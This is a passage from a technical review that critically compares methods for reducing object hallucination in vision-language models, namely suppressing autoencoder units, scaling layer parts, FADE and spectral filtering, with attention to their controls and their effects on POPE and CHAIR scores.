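To show that the intervention corrects errors, the researchers would also have to suppress unit 3541 in photographs that contain a real ball, a test they don't report. Their other examples suggest that the description would omit the real ball too. In a picture that contained a real dog and a real chair, suppressing the chair units removed the chair from the description, and suppressing the dog units strongly enough removed the dog.

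In a similar case, where the model mistook a partly hidden sheep for a dog, the researchers set the dog unit to −10. The autoencoder never produces negative activations, so this does more than switch the unit off. The fixed value replaces the unit's original activation, whether that came from a real dog or from a sheep, so the intervention works only if someone already knows that the object is absent.

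A larger experiment has a similar problem. Setting the image-specific units to zero lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random POPE questions from 84.6% to 63.1%, and the researchers conclude that these units are the main cause of hallucination. But correct "yes" answers fell from about 87% to 50%, while false "yes" answers rose only from 18% to 24%. The model mostly stopped recognising objects that were there, as one would expect once it had lost most of the image's content.

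Setting random units to zero left accuracy at 84.3%, but most of them were probably already zero, because the researchers drew them from outside the 20 most active. Neither this test nor the tennis ball case has a control with equally active units.

The paper also gives a reason to suppress groups of units rather than single ones. In a complex scene, removing a dog from the description required a value of −100 when suppressing one dog unit, but only −10 each when suppressing three. The autoencoder had learned separate units for different breeds and poses, so no single unit covered dogs in general.

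### Scaling down parts of layers

Liu and colleagues intervened on much larger pieces, the attention and feed-forward parts of whole layers. They identified some parts associated with hallucination and others they called "grounding" parts. Restoring the grounding parts had a more positive effect on questions the model normally got right. To weaken the hallucination parts, they multiplied the output of those parts by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models.

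This made false "yes" answers to adversarial questions much rarer but hardly changed accuracy, so the models must also have given fewer correct "yes" answers. Assuming that half of the questions were about present objects, the published figures imply these changes:

| Model | False "yes" | Correct "yes" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |
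| Llama-3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |

Every model lost at least as many correct "yes" answers as false ones, so the effect looks largely like a shift toward answering "no". Liu and colleagues rejected one setting of a rival method because of such a shift, after it lowered InternVL3 8B's correct "yes" answers from 92% to 73%. Their own method lowers them to about 78%.

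The random control shows that the choice of parts matters. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen parts raised the rate of false "yes" answers by 1.1 points in Qwen3-VL, 0.7 in InternVL3 8B and 7.2 in Llama-3.2. A bias toward "no" could still explain the main result, since the selected parts may be the ones that favour "yes". Researchers could check this by making the unmodified model stricter about saying "yes" until its false "yes" answers were as rare as the modified model's, and then comparing how many real objects each model recognised.

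As a second control, Liu and colleagues removed the grounding parts, which lowered accuracy to 50% or 51%, the level of guessing, in all five models. They describe the contrast as a double dissociation, meaning that each group of parts has a distinct effect. But they fully removed one group and only weakened the other. Halving the output of the grounding parts changed accuracy by no more than two points. In InternVL3 14B, it even lowered false "yes" answers from 20% to 8%, although this test had only 100 questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to overlap among the grounding parts, which is plausible, but the two groups would look less different if both were suppressed equally.

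The same intervention reduced errors on AMBER questions about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models. All the AMBER questions in the test have the answer "no", so a bias toward "no" would also improve these scores. Such a bias couldn't be uniform, though, because scores on questions about attributes, such as colour, barely changed in most models.

### Weakening one feed-forward layer

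Guo and colleagues traced wrong answers to the feed-forward layers in the middle of LLaVA-1.5. They applied the logit lens before and after each attention and feed-forward part, and measured how far that part moved the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. They did this for 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which the model got ten wrong:

| Answers | All attention parts | All feed-forward parts | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
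|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| 10 wrong | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

They conclude that attention gathers visual evidence, while the feed-forward layers add expectations learned from text that can override it. Ten wrong answers are a small sample for this conclusion. The contributions also have to add up to roughly the final result, so if attention's share was positive, the feed-forward total for wrong answers was almost certain to be negative.

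Layers 16 to 22 also pushed strongly toward the right answer when the model was right, so they may amplify whatever answer the incoming information supports. If attention brings a misleading signal to the last token and a feed-forward layer turns it into a high score for "yes", this measurement attributes the error to the feed-forward layer. Asking the same questions without the images would help show how much of the push comes from the text alone.

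Guo and colleagues' method, FADE, multiplies the feed-forward output of one layer by 1 − α. The best setting depends on the task. They remove 60% of layer 18's output for POPE, all of layer 20's for descriptions, and only 2% of layer 17's for MME, a broad test of perception. Halving layer 18's output instead would have lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME score of 1,506 by 74 points.

The gains are small. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5's average F1 rose from 85.97 to 86.31. In descriptions, CHAIR_S fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, a drop of 16 out of 500 descriptions, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 80.6% to 78.7%. The method had little effect or did harm in newer models. CHAIR_S fell from 57.4% to 55.8% in Qwen3-VL, stayed at 36.6% in Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% in InternVL3 8B.

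The results for individual layers don't fit the explanation well either. Layer 18 contributed most to the wrong answers, but removing its feed-forward output raised CHAIR_S to 54.0%. Removing the output of any single layer from 11 to 19 made descriptions worse, and removing layer 20's output gave the best result of the 12 layers tested. Choosing the layer by its benchmark score also probably makes the reported gain larger than it would be on new images.

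### Damping directions in the weights

Ali and colleagues altered directions shared by many neurons. They used images with two captions each, one containing invented objects and one checked by people. For each layer, they averaged the model's hidden states over each caption and subtracted one average from the other. They then looked for the directions in which these differences were largest.

Their method, Spectral Representation Filtering, weakens each direction according to the size of the differences along it. A direction with the value λ keeps this share of its original strength:

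1 / (1 + αλ)

With α = 6, a direction with λ = 1.5 keeps 10% of its strength, and one with λ = 0.01 keeps 94%. Ali and colleagues apply this filter to the output weights of feed-forward layers 16 to 32. This changes the output row of every neuron in those layers, but only along certain directions. The change is permanent, so it doesn't slow the model down.

With descriptions limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 19.5% to 15.5% in LLaVA-1.5, from 20.6% to 15.4% in mPLUG-Owl2 and from 28.1% to 17.8% in MiniGPT-4, another early assistant. The paper doesn't report how many real objects the descriptions still mentioned. But GPT-4 rated the filtered descriptions as more detailed on a set of 24 images, so the rates probably didn't fall just because the descriptions contained less.

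POPE shows more clearly how suppression affects correct answers. The published precision and F1 scores on adversarial questions imply that LLaVA-1.5's rate of false "yes" answers fell from 40% to 34%, while its rate of correct ones fell from 88% to 85%. In mPLUG-Owl2, the false rate fell from 59% to 40% and the correct rate from 92% to 88%. mPLUG-Owl2 lost far fewer correct answers for each false one removed than any model in the dual-pathway study, although it started with far more false "yes" answers.

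It is less certain that the filter removes something specific to hallucination. The two captions for an image can also differ in style and wording, so the strongest directions may partly reflect those differences. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of choosing and removing directions but did not test damping random directions by the same amount. They also say that α follows from the strength of the main direction, yet they set it to 70 for descriptions and 6 for POPE, so the task must have influenced the choice.

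The effect seems to be spread over many layers. On A-OKVQA, which tests reasoning about images, filtering layers 16 to 32 raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.5%. Filtering only layers 16 to 24, or only layers 24 to 32, left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Whether smaller units do better

| Method | Unit changed | Models | Example of the effect | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
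| Contrastive Neuron Steering | sparse autoencoder units in the vision encoder | five, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL | CHAIR_S 55.1% → 51.2% in LLaVA-1.5 | random units, probably inactive, and only in the zeroing test | none found; real objects covered on AMBER 51.0% → 52.4% |
| Dual-pathway scaling (Liu and colleagues) | attention and feed-forward parts, 6 to 20 per model | five, including Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2 and InternVL3 | false "yes" on adversarial POPE 18.4% → 4.4% in Llama-3.2 | random parts, in three models | correct "yes" about 88% → 74% |
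| FADE (Guo and colleagues) | feed-forward part of one layer | seven, including LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL | CHAIR_S 49.8% → 46.6% in LLaVA-1.5 | other layers | real objects mentioned 80.6% → 78.7%; lower MME score at the strength used for POPE |
| Spectral filtering (Ali and colleagues) | directions in feed-forward output weights | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 | CHAIR_S 19.5% → 15.5% in LLaVA-1.5 | other ways of choosing directions, none random | correct "yes" on adversarial POPE about 88% → 85% |

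The effects in the table can't be ranked against each other because the studies have different baselines. Before any units are suppressed, LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR_S of 55.1% in one study and 19.5% in another, probably in large part because longer descriptions give it more chances to invent objects.

Comparisons within a study are more useful. Liu and colleagues added a fixed direction to attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention part. This lowered false "yes" answers by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling down whole parts. However, adding the direction did slightly better in InternVL3 8B, where it reduced false answers by 11 points and accuracy by one, while scaling reduced them by 10 and two.

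Guo and colleagues' comparison suggests that the strength of an intervention can matter more than its size. VISTA, which adds precomputed directions to LLaVA-1.5's hidden states, lowered CHAIR_S by 30.6 points, almost ten times as much as FADE. But it also lowered the share of real objects mentioned by 18.0 points, compared with 1.9 for FADE. Both methods therefore lowered CHAIR_S by about 1.7 points for each point of real objects lost. PAI, which increases the model's attention to image tokens, lowered it by about 2.4.

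The evidence for single units is the weakest because it consists of a few chosen pictures. CNS changes many units at once, so its benchmark scores don't show what any one of them does. CNS is the only one of the four methods that appears to reduce invented objects without losing real ones, but that result needs repeating without random sampling.

A fair test would apply all four methods to one model and adjust their strengths until each lost the same share of real objects, say two percentage points. The best method would be the one that left the fewest invented objects. The test should also include the unmodified model with a stricter threshold for answering "yes" and a shorter length limit on descriptions, since both could reduce invented objects without changing any unit.
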